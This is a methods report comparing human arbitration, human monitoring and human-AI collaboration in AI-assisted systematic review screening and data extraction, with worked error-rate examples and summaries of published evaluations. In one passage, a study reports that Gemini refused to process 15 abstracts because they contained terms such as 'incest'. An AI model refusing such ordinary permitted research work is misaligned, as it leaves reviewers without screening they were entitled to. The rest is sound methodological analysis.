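# Human arbitration, human monitoring and human-AI collaboration in AI-assisted evidence synthesis

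## How evidence reviews work and where mistakes enter

Evidence synthesis means finding, selecting, appraising and combining the studies that bear on a question. Its most rigorous form is the systematic review, in which a team fixes its methods in advance and then tries to find every relevant study. Guideline panels and the agencies that decide which treatments a health system pays for rely on these reviews, and most research on how to conduct them comes from medicine. A systematic review typically takes over 67 weeks and can cost up to about US$141,000, according to *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026).

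Much of that time goes into thousands of small, repetitive judgements, many of which AI systems can now make. Teams can divide the work in several ways. A person may settle disagreements between independent judgements (human arbitration), audit decisions the AI has already made (human monitoring), or decide each item while seeing the AI's suggestion (human-AI collaboration). Each arrangement catches some mistakes but misses others. Comparing them requires knowing what the judgements are and how often people get them wrong without AI.

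### The stages of a review

Cochrane is an international organisation that produces health care reviews and sets standards for them. Its *Selecting studies* (2022) divides the review process into ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. Most of the judgements that matter for this report occur in five stages: search, screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias assessment and synthesis.

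A review team might ask whether people who lose weight before a knee or hip replacement do better during and after the operation. The team first turns the question into eligibility criteria. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual five headings: population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and study design. Here the population is people having a joint replaced, the intervention is weight loss beforehand, the comparator is no weight loss, and the outcomes might include infections or length of hospital stay.

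Next, the team runs a deliberately broad query in several bibliographic databases and removes duplicates. For a published review of this question, *Associations Between Weight Loss Prior to Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, the query returned 5,189 articles, 1,502 of them duplicates.

Screening means deciding which retrieved records are relevant, in two passes. In the first, reviewers read only titles and abstracts. In the weight-loss review, they read 3,687 and kept 88. In the second pass, they sought the full text of those 88 articles and rejected 67 because they studied the wrong patients or outcomes, were not primary research, or could not be obtained. That left 21 studies, or about one record in 176.

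Data extraction means copying or coding facts and results from the included studies into a structured form. The unit of interest is the study, not the article, and one trial may appear in several articles that share no authors and do not refer to each other (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024, *Collecting data*). The extractor has to link these articles, then record the design, the participants, the treatments and the results for each group. Mistakes include mistyped numbers, results from the wrong time point and omitted outcomes. Tu and colleagues single out a common confusion between the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ from one another, and the standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is and shrinks as the sample grows.

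In the risk-of-bias assessment, reviewers judge how far flaws in each study could have distorted its result. The standard tool for randomised trials covers randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, how the outcome was measured, and selective reporting. Synthesis then combines the studies. In a meta-analysis, which does this statistically, the team computes an effect size for each study and takes a weighted average. Earlier mistakes either put wrong numbers that look normal into this average or leave results out of it.

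### Measuring a screening decision

Each screening decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Truly relevant | Truly irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer keeps the record | correct inclusion (a) | wrong inclusion (b) |
| Reviewer excludes the record | wrong exclusion (c) | correct exclusion (d) |

Recall is the share of relevant records that the reviewer keeps, a / (a + c). A reviewer who keeps 18 of 20 relevant records has a recall of 0.90, however many irrelevant records there are. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, a / (a + b). Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the reviewer correctly excludes, d / (b + d). Many papers call recall "sensitivity". *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, surveyed 222 evaluations of AI tools and counted 51 that used one name and 50 that used the other.

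Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless in screening because relevant records are rare. A reviewer who excluded all 3,687 abstracts in the weight-loss review would have been right 99.4% of the time but had a recall of zero.

All of these measures need a reference standard, a set of answers that the evaluator treats as correct. This is nearly always the final list from an earlier human review, which may itself contain mistakes.

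### Two reviewers and a third

The traditional safeguard is duplication. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to independently decide whether each study is eligible, and requires the team to agree in advance how it will resolve disagreements. Duplication is meant to reduce mistakes and the chance that one person's biases shape the selection. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, Cochrane considers two people desirable but not mandatory. JBI, another publisher of review methods, is stricter. Its *Selection of studies* asks for two or more reviewers at both passes, with disputes settled by consensus or a third reviewer. For data extraction, Cochrane requires duplicate work on outcome data, which feed directly into the conclusions, but not on descriptive characteristics of the studies.

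At the abstract stage, some teams move a record to full-text review if even one screener votes to include it, rather than having a third person settle disagreements. This rule loses fewer relevant studies but creates more reading. Many of the published figures on double screening depend on which rule the team followed.

### How often people get it wrong

For years, the handbooks' case for two screeners rested mostly on one experiment, in which four reviewers screened about 22,500 records in overlapping pairs. According to *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), single reviewers missed 8% of eligible reports on average, with a range from 0 to 24%, while pairs missed between 0 and 1%. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) pooled that experiment with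 three others. Across 23 single screenings by nine people, the median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%. The highest figure came from one reviewer who missed 11 of 19 studies. Experience seemed to matter, with a median of 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three others, but three people is a small sample.

The best test of single-reviewer screening is a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). The researchers assigned 280 participants on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers, to screen 100 abstracts each on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They compared the resulting 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, with two published reviews. Single reviewers had a recall of 86.6% and pairs 97.5%, so the share of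 missed studies fell from about 13% to about 3%. Specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, which suggests that pairs kept a record if either reviewer voted to include it.

Those figures also allow a rough check on whether two reviewers err independently. If they did, and one vote was enough to include an abstract, pairs should have had a recall of 98.2% and a specificity of 62.7%. The observed recall differs from this prediction by less than the margin of error, but the observed specificity differs by more. Reviewers apparently tended to misjudge the same abstracts. Such errors are called correlated, meaning that two judges make them on the same items more often than expected by chance.

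Uninformative abstracts are one cause of screening mistakes. In *Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening*, Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 924 decisions on 73 studies from an earlier methods study. Reviewers wrongly excluded a study 18.4% of the time when its abstract gave too little information about it, compared with 6.0% when the information was sufficient. A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would catch a smaller share of these mistakes when the abstract was uninformative. Both reviewers would miss about 3.4% of the studies with uninformative abstracts and under 0.4% of the others.

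Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, studied 25 ordinary working reviews from one American centre, covering 139,467 records, rather than running an experiment. They report an error rate of 10.76%, counting as an error any single reviewer's abstract decision that does not match the final list of included studies. Keeping an abstract that later fails at full text therefore counts as an error. About 18% of records passed the abstract stage and only 5.5% ended up in the reviews, which implies that more than half of the errors were wrong inclusions, many of them sensible caution. Wang and colleagues also note that when both reviewers exclude a relevant abstract, it drops out of the process and nobody can count the error.

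Reviewers can still wrongly exclude reports after reading the full article. Stoll, Izadi and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of a Second Reviewer for Study Selection in Systematic Reviews*, followed two highly experienced reviewers through 15,000 records, 507 full texts and 242 included reports. The two reviewers wrongly excluded 22 and 16 of the eventually included reports at the abstract stage, and 29 and 16 at the full-text stage. Each of these reports was kept because the other reviewer disagreed.

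Data extraction looks more error-prone than screening, though the evidence is thinner. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies of extraction errors. In one, a statistician checked the reviews of a Cochrane group and found errors in half of them. In another, researchers re-extracted data from two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the original extraction was materially wrong for at least one of the two trials. Experience made little difference to extraction, with extractors at every level getting roughly a quarter of items wrong.

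Only one of the six studies compared ways of using a second person. When data were extracted from 30 trials, one extractor with a second person checking made about 22% more errors than two people extracting independently. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, and the pooled results hardly differed between the two methods. Checking someone else's answer is a different task from producing one's own, and this also applies when the first answer comes from a machine.

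Duplication does not remove every error either. In a more recent randomised trial, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, double-checking reduced error rates measured per study from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for other trials.

### What AI tools do now

Published reviews that report using AI mostly use it for the first pass of screening. Abogunrin and colleagues, at least one of whom works at the drug company Roche, found 111 health reviews published up to September 2025 that reported using AI, with 134 separate uses in total. Of these, 88 were in title and abstract screening and 21 in data extraction. Search strategy, risk-of-bias assessment, full-text screening and synthesis each accounted for ten or fewer.

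At the search stage, language models and specialised tools suggest terms and synonyms. The most common screening method is active learning, in which reviewers label a first batch of records and the software uses those labels to move the records most likely to be relevant to the front. The order changes as reviewers label more records. The team then either reads everything or stops after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. For extraction, language models read the full article and fill in a form, which a person checks or completes. A few teams have used AI to draft risk-of-bias judgements. Abogunrin and colleagues state that no tool worked fully autonomously, although they also report that one analysis of themes ran without human intervention.

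Research on the tools follows a similar pattern. Of the 222 evaluations that Harasgama and colleagues collected, 62% concerned title and abstract screening and 26% data extraction. Only nine reported any effect on time or workload, and only one was a randomised trial. Both surveys stop in 2025, and better models have since replaced many of those they cover.

### A worked example

The rest of the comparison uses one example, and all its numbers are assumed. A search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. A human screener has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The AI has 0.95 for both. An arbiter, the third person who settles disagreements, has the same recall and specificity as the human screener. Judging an abstract takes 30 seconds, and reading a full text takes 5 minutes.

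These are round figures, not estimates, but most are within the range of the evidence. The recall of 0.90 lies between the trial's 86.6% and the 95% implied by Waffenschmidt and colleagues' median. The specificity is higher than human reviewers achieved in the trial. The times are somewhat shorter than the 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full text that Wang and colleagues cite.

One person working alone makes 10,000 decisions, keeps 180 relevant records and misses 20. They also wrongly keep 490 (5%) of the 9,800 irrelevant records. So even with a specificity of 0.95, only 180 of the 670 records kept are relevant, a precision of 27%.

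If a second reviewer and an arbiter are added and errors are independent, both reviewers miss a given relevant record with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which loses 2 of the 200. They disagree on another 18%, or 36 records, and the arbiter wrongly rejects a tenth of those, which loses 3.6 more and brings the total to 5.6. The arbiter also decides 931 disagreements over irrelevant records, so the three people together make 20,967 decisions.

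| Human-only method | Abstract decisions | Relevant studies missed | Wrong inclusions | Full texts to read | Hours, abstracts plus full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10,000 | 20 | 490 | 670 | 139 |
| Two reviewers and an arbiter | 20,967 | 5.6 | 71 | 265 | 197 |
| Two reviewers, one vote keeps a record | 20,000 | 2 | 956 | 1,154 | 263 |

(The hours allow for one reader per full text.)

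If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, most of the studies lost under conventional double review are lost by the arbiter rather than missed by both reviewers. If both reviewers always missed the same 20 records, they would never disagree about them, so the arbiter would never see them and all 20 would be lost. Real pairs of reviewers lose somewhere between 5.6 records, the figure under independence, and 20.

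The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. A wrong inclusion wastes five minutes, because someone will read the full text and normally reject the article. After a wrong exclusion, nobody opens the article again unless it turns up in the team's searches outside databases. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe an orthopaedic review in which 11 of 134 eligible publications were wrongly screened out and all 11 were recovered from the reference lists of the included studies. They found no other study of recovery methods, and they rated this one's risk of bias as high. The example therefore treats a wrongly excluded study as lost.

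## What distinguishes the three configurations

A configuration is a fixed allocation of tasks that states who judges first, who sees what and who decides. Whether anyone looks again at a wrongly excluded study depends on it. The three configurations differ in who judges an item first, whether the human sees the AI's answer before judging, and which items a human ever sees.

In human arbitration, two judges, at least one of them an AI, assess each item independently, and a human decides only where they disagree. In human monitoring, the AI's decisions stand unless a human overturns them after checking a sample, the cases the software flags, or the system's overall performance. In human-AI collaboration, the AI supplies a suggestion or draft for an item, and a human who can see it makes the decision.

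| Configuration | Who judges first | Does the human see the AI's answer before judging? | Items a human sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arbitration, one human and one AI judge | Both, separately | The reviewer does not; the arbiter may | All |
| Human arbitration, AI judges only | The AI systems, separately | The arbiter may | Only disagreements |
| Human monitoring | The AI | Depends on the audit | A sample, flagged cases, or only summary figures |
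| Human-AI collaboration | Usually the AI | Yes | All |

Arbitration has two rows because the second judge can be a person or another AI. A human second judge reads every record, but when the second judge is an AI, people may read only a few.

The three configurations can also be distinguished by what would happen if the humans stopped work halfway through. Under collaboration, the remaining records would stay undecided. Under monitoring, the AI's answers would stand. Under arbitration between AI systems, the answers they agreed on would stand and the disputed records would stay undecided.

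### One abstract in each configuration

Suppose the search on weight loss before joint replacement returns a trial of a liquid diet before knee surgery. The abstract reports only weight and knee pain. The full article also reports wound infections, an eligible outcome, so the trial is relevant. The AI wrongly recommends excluding it because the abstract reports no eligible outcome.

Under human arbitration, a reviewer reads the abstract without seeing the AI's recommendation to exclude the trial. If she votes to keep it, an arbiter resolves the conflict. If she also votes to exclude it, the trial drops out. This is an unflagged error, a mistake that no step of the configuration flags to a human. If the second judge is another AI that also votes to exclude the trial, no human reads the abstract.

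Under human monitoring, the AI excludes the trial and the exclusion takes effect. If auditors re-read a random tenth of the exclusions, they have a one in ten chance of drawing this one. They might also see it if the AI reported low confidence, but they would miss a confident mistake outside the sample. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses this configuration. Its AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract their data for a meta-analysis that updates itself. After the first full search, the authors checked 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study.

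Under human-AI collaboration, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation beside the record, perhaps with a reason such as "no eligible outcome", then reads the abstract and decides. A human is certain to see the trial, but may first have read a plausible reason to reject it.

### Other names for the same arrangements

Each of the three names has appeared in print, but apparently no publication uses all three as a set. In *Responsible AI Adoption in HEOR Through Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Frameworks* (HEOR is health economics and outcomes research), Marwaha, Kaur and colleagues (2026) use "human arbitration" for a workflow in which AI acts as the second reviewer. They work at Pharmacoevidence, which has its own AI review tool. A human settles disagreements and any answer in which the AI has low confidence, which together make up 5% of records by the company's own figures. The low-confidence rule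 adds monitoring to arbitration as defined above, because it can send a person to a record on which both reviewers agree.

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses "human monitoring" for cases where a person watches a system and may intervene, which fits the definition here. "Human-AI collaboration" is used less consistently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, applies it to AI that informs a human decision and to AI that drafts something for a human to review and sign off. Both uses match the definition above. But Lazaros and colleagues use the term for nearly any joint work, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, even applies it to a system meant to take over a large volume of decisions instead of assisting with individual ones.

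More familiar terms place the human in, on or out of "the loop". *Let Me Take Over* tentatively traces the word "loop" to control theory, where a system repeatedly measures and corrects its state. An expert group's ethics guidelines for the European Union list human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as forms of oversight. The clearest working definitions come from hospitals. In *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) define a human as in the loop when staff review the AI's output and decide whether and how to use it, and on the loop when the AI acts first and staff review some of its actions afterwards. Even their "automated" category sends difficult cases to people, so it still counts as monitoring by the definitions above.

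Human in command is harder to match to one configuration. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define it as ultimate human authority over a system, including its objectives. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, while their example of a human in the loop is a researcher who reviews an AI's selection of trial participants. The two jobs are much the same, and both look like human-AI collaboration. Human in command makes more sense as a description of governance. A team can stay in command of any of the three configurations if it chooses the system's aims and can switch it off.

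"AI in the loop" has at least two meanings. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), it means a form of human-AI collaboration in which the human controls the decision and the AI supports it, as when a physician chooses among treatment plans that an AI has generated. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a form of human arbitration in which a human screens every record, an AI acts as second screener and a human reconciles the results.

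| Term | Usual meaning | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person takes part in the decisions | Could be any of the three |
| Human on the loop | The AI acts while a person watches and can step in | Human monitoring |
| Human out of the loop | The AI acts alone | None, unless flagged cases still reach people |
| Human in command | People keep authority over the system and its aims | Compatible with all three |
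| AI in the loop, in Natarajan and colleagues | A human decides with AI support | Human-AI collaboration |
| AI in the loop, in Yamoah and colleagues | An AI is the second screener | Human arbitration |

Terms such as "human in the loop" mostly describe how much authority a person has and when they use it. They usually don't specify whether the person saw the AI's answer before forming their own, so none of them is a standard term for arbitration. The closest is "human along the loop", listed by Lazaros and colleagues, which describes people and AI doing related tasks in parallel.

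### Why "human in the loop" does not identify a configuration

"Human in the loop" is the most common label and the least informative, because papers define it differently. Poursoltan and colleagues use it to mean that a human makes the decision, whereas Natarajan and colleagues say it properly describes systems in which the AI makes the decision and people supply corrections or guidance.

Evidence synthesis papers use the label no more consistently. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses it for experts confirming, correcting or rejecting each AI extraction before it enters the synthesis, which is collaboration. *Multi AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews* (2026) uses it for several models screening the records while people concentrate on the uncertain ones, which is much closer to arbitration between AI systems. *Integrating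 Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* applies it to tools that rank, classify or filter records while people verify the inclusions. If nobody checks the records a tool filtered out, the AI alone has decided to exclude them.

Even one research group can use the label in two ways, as two papers co-written by Schroeder and Yamoah show. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a process in which a person must approve every extracted value. In the later screening paper, Yamoah and colleagues use it for an AI that screens first and a human who reviews its work. They tested a very small language model, trained on decisions from the same review, on 8,277 records, of which 34 were relevant. If a person had read only the records the model kept, they would have seen about 1,150, including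 31 of the 34 relevant ones, and nobody would have read the other 7,100 or so.

The difference in human work can be larger still. *Defining Human-in-the-Loop in AI-Augmented Screening* (Betts, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "human-in-the-loop" both to an AI second reviewer and to a system of three language models that passes its conflicts and low-confidence answers to a person. Of 378 records, the three-model system sent four to a human, whereas a human working with an AI second reviewer would have read all 378. The paper puts the savings in time and cost at around 50% with an AI second reviewer and more than 90% with the three models. Its authors work for the drug company UCB and for Pharmacoevidence, so these are a vendor's results, and they come from one small set of records. They do show that two teams could truthfully report a human in the loop when one had read about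 a hundred times as many abstracts as the other.

*Beyond evaluation*, a guide from Covidence, a company that sells review software, treats oversight as a matter of degree.

### Verification and judgement

Knowing which records a person saw is not enough to know what they did with them. *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (Frederickson, 2026) separates verification from judgement. Verification means checking an output against a target that someone has already fixed, such as whether an extracted number matches the one in the article. Judgement, in Frederickson's narrower sense, means choosing the target or choosing which kind of mistake to risk.

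Frederickson's main screening case is the borderline record. Suppose an abstract describes an exercise programme before hip replacement in which some patients happened to lose weight. Two careful reviewers could read it correctly and still disagree about whether this counts as a weight-loss intervention. If one in twenty such abstracts leads to a relevant study, and each full text takes five minutes to check, keeping all twenty takes 100 minutes and finds one study. A team preparing a surgical guideline would probably spend that time, while a team making a quick map of the field might not. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer does not solve the problem unless the team states its decision rule and the trade-off behind it.

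He gives two other examples. When a team compares treatments across trials, how similar the patients need to be depends on the comparison. When trials measure an outcome in different ways, the team has to choose between including more trials and combining only comparable results.

Frederickson works for a consultancy, Precision AQ, and his analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how often each job arises. *AutoAnalysis* provides limited evidence. It used a second AI, from a different model family, to audit the first one's screening decisions. The two agreed on 90%, and the paper describes the disagreements as borderline eligibility calls. If that is typical, an arbiter spends much of the time deciding how to apply the eligibility criteria and relatively little correcting clear mistakes. Borderline cases also make recall and specificity harder to measure, because an AI that keeps more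 of them than the original reviewers did may have applied a more generous rule rather than made more mistakes.

The boundary between the two jobs is less firm than the definitions suggest. Frederickson counts confirming that a study meets an eligibility criterion as verification, but this holds only if the criterion is precise enough to settle the case. Teams can make some of the judgements at the start. In *EviStreams* (2026), a platform for extracting clinical data, a reviewer approves or edits the plan for extracting each field before any code runs, and tests the field's definition on a handful of papers. These steps define what to extract, and reviewers then check each extracted value against its source passage.

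### Cases that test the definitions

If an AI is the second reviewer and the arbiter can see which answer came from it, the process is still human arbitration, because the definition requires independence only between the first two judgements. The arbiter might defer to the AI, though, so hiding the source of each answer is a sensible precaution. If the first reviewer can see the AI's answer before voting, the process is collaboration, whatever name the software uses, and agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

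Arbitration also does not require a human among the first judges. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), two language models screen without seeing each other's answers and an author adjudicates. The paper notes that two language models "are not two independent human screeners". *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes a workflow that combines arbitration with monitoring. Several people first screen 10–20% of the records to test whether the models perform well enough to continue. Three models then decide the records on which they are unanimous, and a human decides the rest.

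AI ranking is harder to classify. If the team reads every record, people still make all the decisions, although a record's place in the queue hints at the AI's prediction. If the team stops early, the records below the stopping point are excluded because of their rank, without a human judging them. For those records, the configuration is monitoring if somebody checks a sample and unsupervised automation if nobody does. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, calls for an explicit stopping rule, but DESTINY's *research questions*, a list of topics for methods research, still includes the question of which stopping rules are reliable.

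A reviewer who accepts every suggestion is, by definition, taking part in human-AI collaboration, because she decides each item, however little attention she gives it. Her review may be no safer than full automation. AIDE, the extraction tool that Schroeder and colleagues built, makes users record each value separately, and the developers have not added the "record all" button that some users requested. With that button, people would no longer decide each item, and the tool would allow something closer to monitoring, or no oversight at all. Even without it, a user can click through the values without reading them. A low rate of edits doesn't show whether users are checking carefully, since, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, it may reflect an accurate AI or too little scrutiny.

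One review can use several configurations. In *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first excluded papers with clearly unrelated titles, then sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A human read only the titles at levels 2 and 3 and the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. Two people then assessed the full texts independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The AI decided alone at the first step, people worked from its grades at the second, and the full-text step was conventional double review. A configuration therefore has to describe one kind of decision at one stage, rather than a whole review.

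Sometimes a single stage needs two labels. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a language model proposed a decision on each of 687 records. Both reviewers examined the 24 records it proposed to keep or retrieve, which is collaboration. For the 663 proposed exclusions, the authors describe a check on a random 66, which is monitoring. They also state that two reviewers screened all the records and made all the final decisions, but if the described checks were the only human reading, 597 exclusions rested on the model's answer alone.

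Reporting how many items AI and people each handled would remove the ambiguity. *ReviewPilot* (2026) notes that under PRISMA, the main reporting standard for systematic reviews, teams that use automation should report how many records the tool excluded and how many a human excluded. The checklist in *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) extends this to other stages, with separate counts for items processed by AI, by people or by both.

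## Human arbitration: people decide where independent judgements differ

Human arbitration keeps the design of conventional double review but has an AI make one or both of the first judgements. When the two judgements about a record differ, one of them must be wrong, so a person reviews the record and decides. Because the person reviews only disagreements, they do not see records on which both judges made the same mistake.

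### How the procedure works

When a human and an AI screen as a pair, the team first writes its eligibility criteria into a prompt and tests the prompt on records that people have already screened. A reviewer and the AI then screen every record separately, software compares their decisions, and an arbiter decides the records on which they differ. The team therefore doesn't need a second reviewer to read every record. Yamoah and colleagues concluded that their results supported using their model this way more than letting it screen first.

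With AI judges only, the first reviewer's reading disappears too. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* follows such a workflow through one review of 2,514 records. Three people independently screened 249 of them and agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They talked through the conflicts, sharpened the criteria and screened another 222, this time reaching 0.82. The 471 consensus decisions became the test set. The researchers rewrote the prompt 22 times before GPT-4 matched the consensus well enough, then gave the final version to Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.0. (All three models are now several generations old.)

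All the models agreed on 402 of the 471 test records and on 1,647 of the remaining 2,043, and those 1,647 decisions stood. That left 396 records for people, including 15 that Gemini had refused to process because of terms such as "incest". One reviewer screened the 396 without seeing the models' labels, a colleague compared the answers with the models' majority vote, and a subject expert settled the 120 mismatches. The paper counts 1,458 human decisions, 71% fewer than the 5,028 that double review would have required. That count includes only two reviewers for each test record, although three people screened them. Counting all three gives 1,929 decisions, or 62% fewer than double review.

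### The errors that nobody sees

How many relevant studies a pair loses depends on how often its two members miss the same ones. Suppose one judge misses a share q₁ of the relevant records and the other a share q₂. If their errors are independent, both miss a share q₁q₂. If not, the calculation also needs φ, the correlation of their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent, positive when the judges tend to miss the same records and negative when they tend to miss different ones. The share that both miss is

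q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. If each judge scores 1 for missing a relevant record and 0 for keeping it, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus q₁q₂, and the square root in the formula is the product of their standard deviations. The correlation is the covariance divided by that product, so the joint miss rate is q₁q₂ plus the correlation times the square root.

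In the worked example, the human misses 10% of the 200 relevant records and the AI misses 5%. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the relevant records, or one record. They disagree about another 28, and the arbiter, who also misses 10%, wrongly rejects 2.8 of these. The arbiter also has to decide 931 disagreements over irrelevant records, which brings the two people's total to about 10,960 decisions.

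The square root is 0.065, so with φ = 0.3 the joint miss rate rises to about 0.025, or 4.9 studies. The arbiter now sees only 20 disputed relevant records and wrongly excludes two, bringing the total to 6.9 missed studies. The table uses the same φ for irrelevant records, where it measures the two judges' tendency to wrongly keep the same ones.

| First judges | φ | Missed by both | Lost by the arbiter | Total missed | Wrong inclusions | Human abstract decisions |
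|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 71 | 20,967 |
| Human and AI | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 71 | 10,959 |
| Human and AI | 0.3 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 197 | 10,672 |
| Two AIs | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 71 | 950 |
| Two AIs | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 322 | 380 |
| One AI, no arbiter | – | – | – | 10.0 | 490 | 0 |

As the models' errors become more correlated, fewer disagreements reach the arbiter and the review misses more studies. A team that sees few disagreements therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its two models are both highly accurate or make the same mistakes.

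When the judges' miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. For the human-AI pair, the maximum is about 0.69, which occurs when the human misses all ten studies that the AI misses, plus ten more. The arbiter rejects one of the ten that only the human missed, so the pair loses 11 studies, one more than the AI would lose alone.

The values 0.3 and 0.6 are assumptions. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* provides a rare direct measurement, comparing two recent models, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with human full-text decisions on 38 eligible studies. Qwen wrongly excluded four studies, and DeepSeek wrongly excluded the same four plus one more. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 0.5 shared misses on average. The counts imply a φ of 0.88, but the convenience sample was small and only one person labelled it. The models never agreed on a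 wrong inclusion, so all their shared errors were exclusions of eligible studies.

### Tests of the pairs

*Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review* (Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of screening the same 862 abstracts and 204 full texts: two people working independently, whose decisions served as the reference standard; one person alone; one person and an AI working independently; an AI with a human quality check; and an AI alone. All the researchers work for IQVIA, a consultancy. Their AI was a GPT-4 pipeline, which newer models have long since surpassed.

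| | Abstract recall | Abstract precision | Full-text recall | Full-text precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | about 90% | about 60% | 78% | 96% |
| Human and AI | 98% | 83% | 100% | 97% |

The AI alone kept too many irrelevant abstracts and then rejected too many relevant articles at full text. Adding a human reviewer corrected both problems. The AI's contribution is harder to judge because the conference abstract doesn't report results for the single human reviewer. It also omits how the pair settled disagreements and whether its human member was one of the two people who created the reference standard, which would have given the pair an advantage. The researchers did find 18 mistakes in that standard.

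Relevant records were also unusually common. The reported recall, precision and specificity imply that about 26% of the abstracts were relevant, compared with 2% in the worked example. At 2%, with the same recall and 93% specificity, the pair's precision would fall from 83% to about 22%.

*Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review* (Witkowski, Martin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests to cover arbitration between AI systems. The researchers, who work for the consultancy Crystallise, ran three models over 26,778 records from five reviews and compared the results with human decisions. Two were small open models. The third, which they call their frontier model, was gpt-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. The workflow accepted unanimous decisions and sent disagreements to people.

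The models decided between 48% and 79% of the records without human arbitration. In the two reviews with well-specified criteria, recall was at least 99% and no more than about 1% of the automatic exclusions were wrong. In a review of the burden of rare infections, 6% of the automatic exclusions were wrong. In a broad review of genomic testing in cancer, where most of the automatic decisions were to keep records, human reviewers had kept 38% of those that the models unanimously excluded. If the recall figures assume that people decide every disputed record correctly, as the retrospective design suggests, any relevant records that the arbiter wrongly excluded would reduce recall below these figures.

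In a separate analysis, Witkowski and colleagues had a small model re-screen everything that gpt-5-nano had excluded. Where the two models failed on different records, the small one recovered 60–75% of the missed studies, which raised recall from 96.3% to 98.9% in a review of chronic liver disease. In other reviews it usually repeated the first model's mistakes and recovered only 5–26%. If both models had the 5% miss rate of the worked example, φ would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the higher recovery range and 0.7 to 0.95 for the lower one. A team therefore can't assume that a published correlation for a pair of models will hold in its own review.

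### Why agreement is a poor safety test

Some workflows let the models take over only after they pass a test on records with known answers. *Using full agreement* requires the models' unanimous decisions to reach an alpha of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall). When the researchers applied their method to four older datasets, three would have passed. In two of them, however, the models had unanimously excluded 12% and 15% of the relevant records on which they agreed. High precision kept the F1 scores high enough to pass despite the missed studies.

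In the researchers' own test set, the models unanimously excluded one of 50 relevant records. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. One person later screened the other unanimous records, which brought the count to two out of 237. This result is more reassuring, although a single reviewer may have missed some of the same studies as the models.

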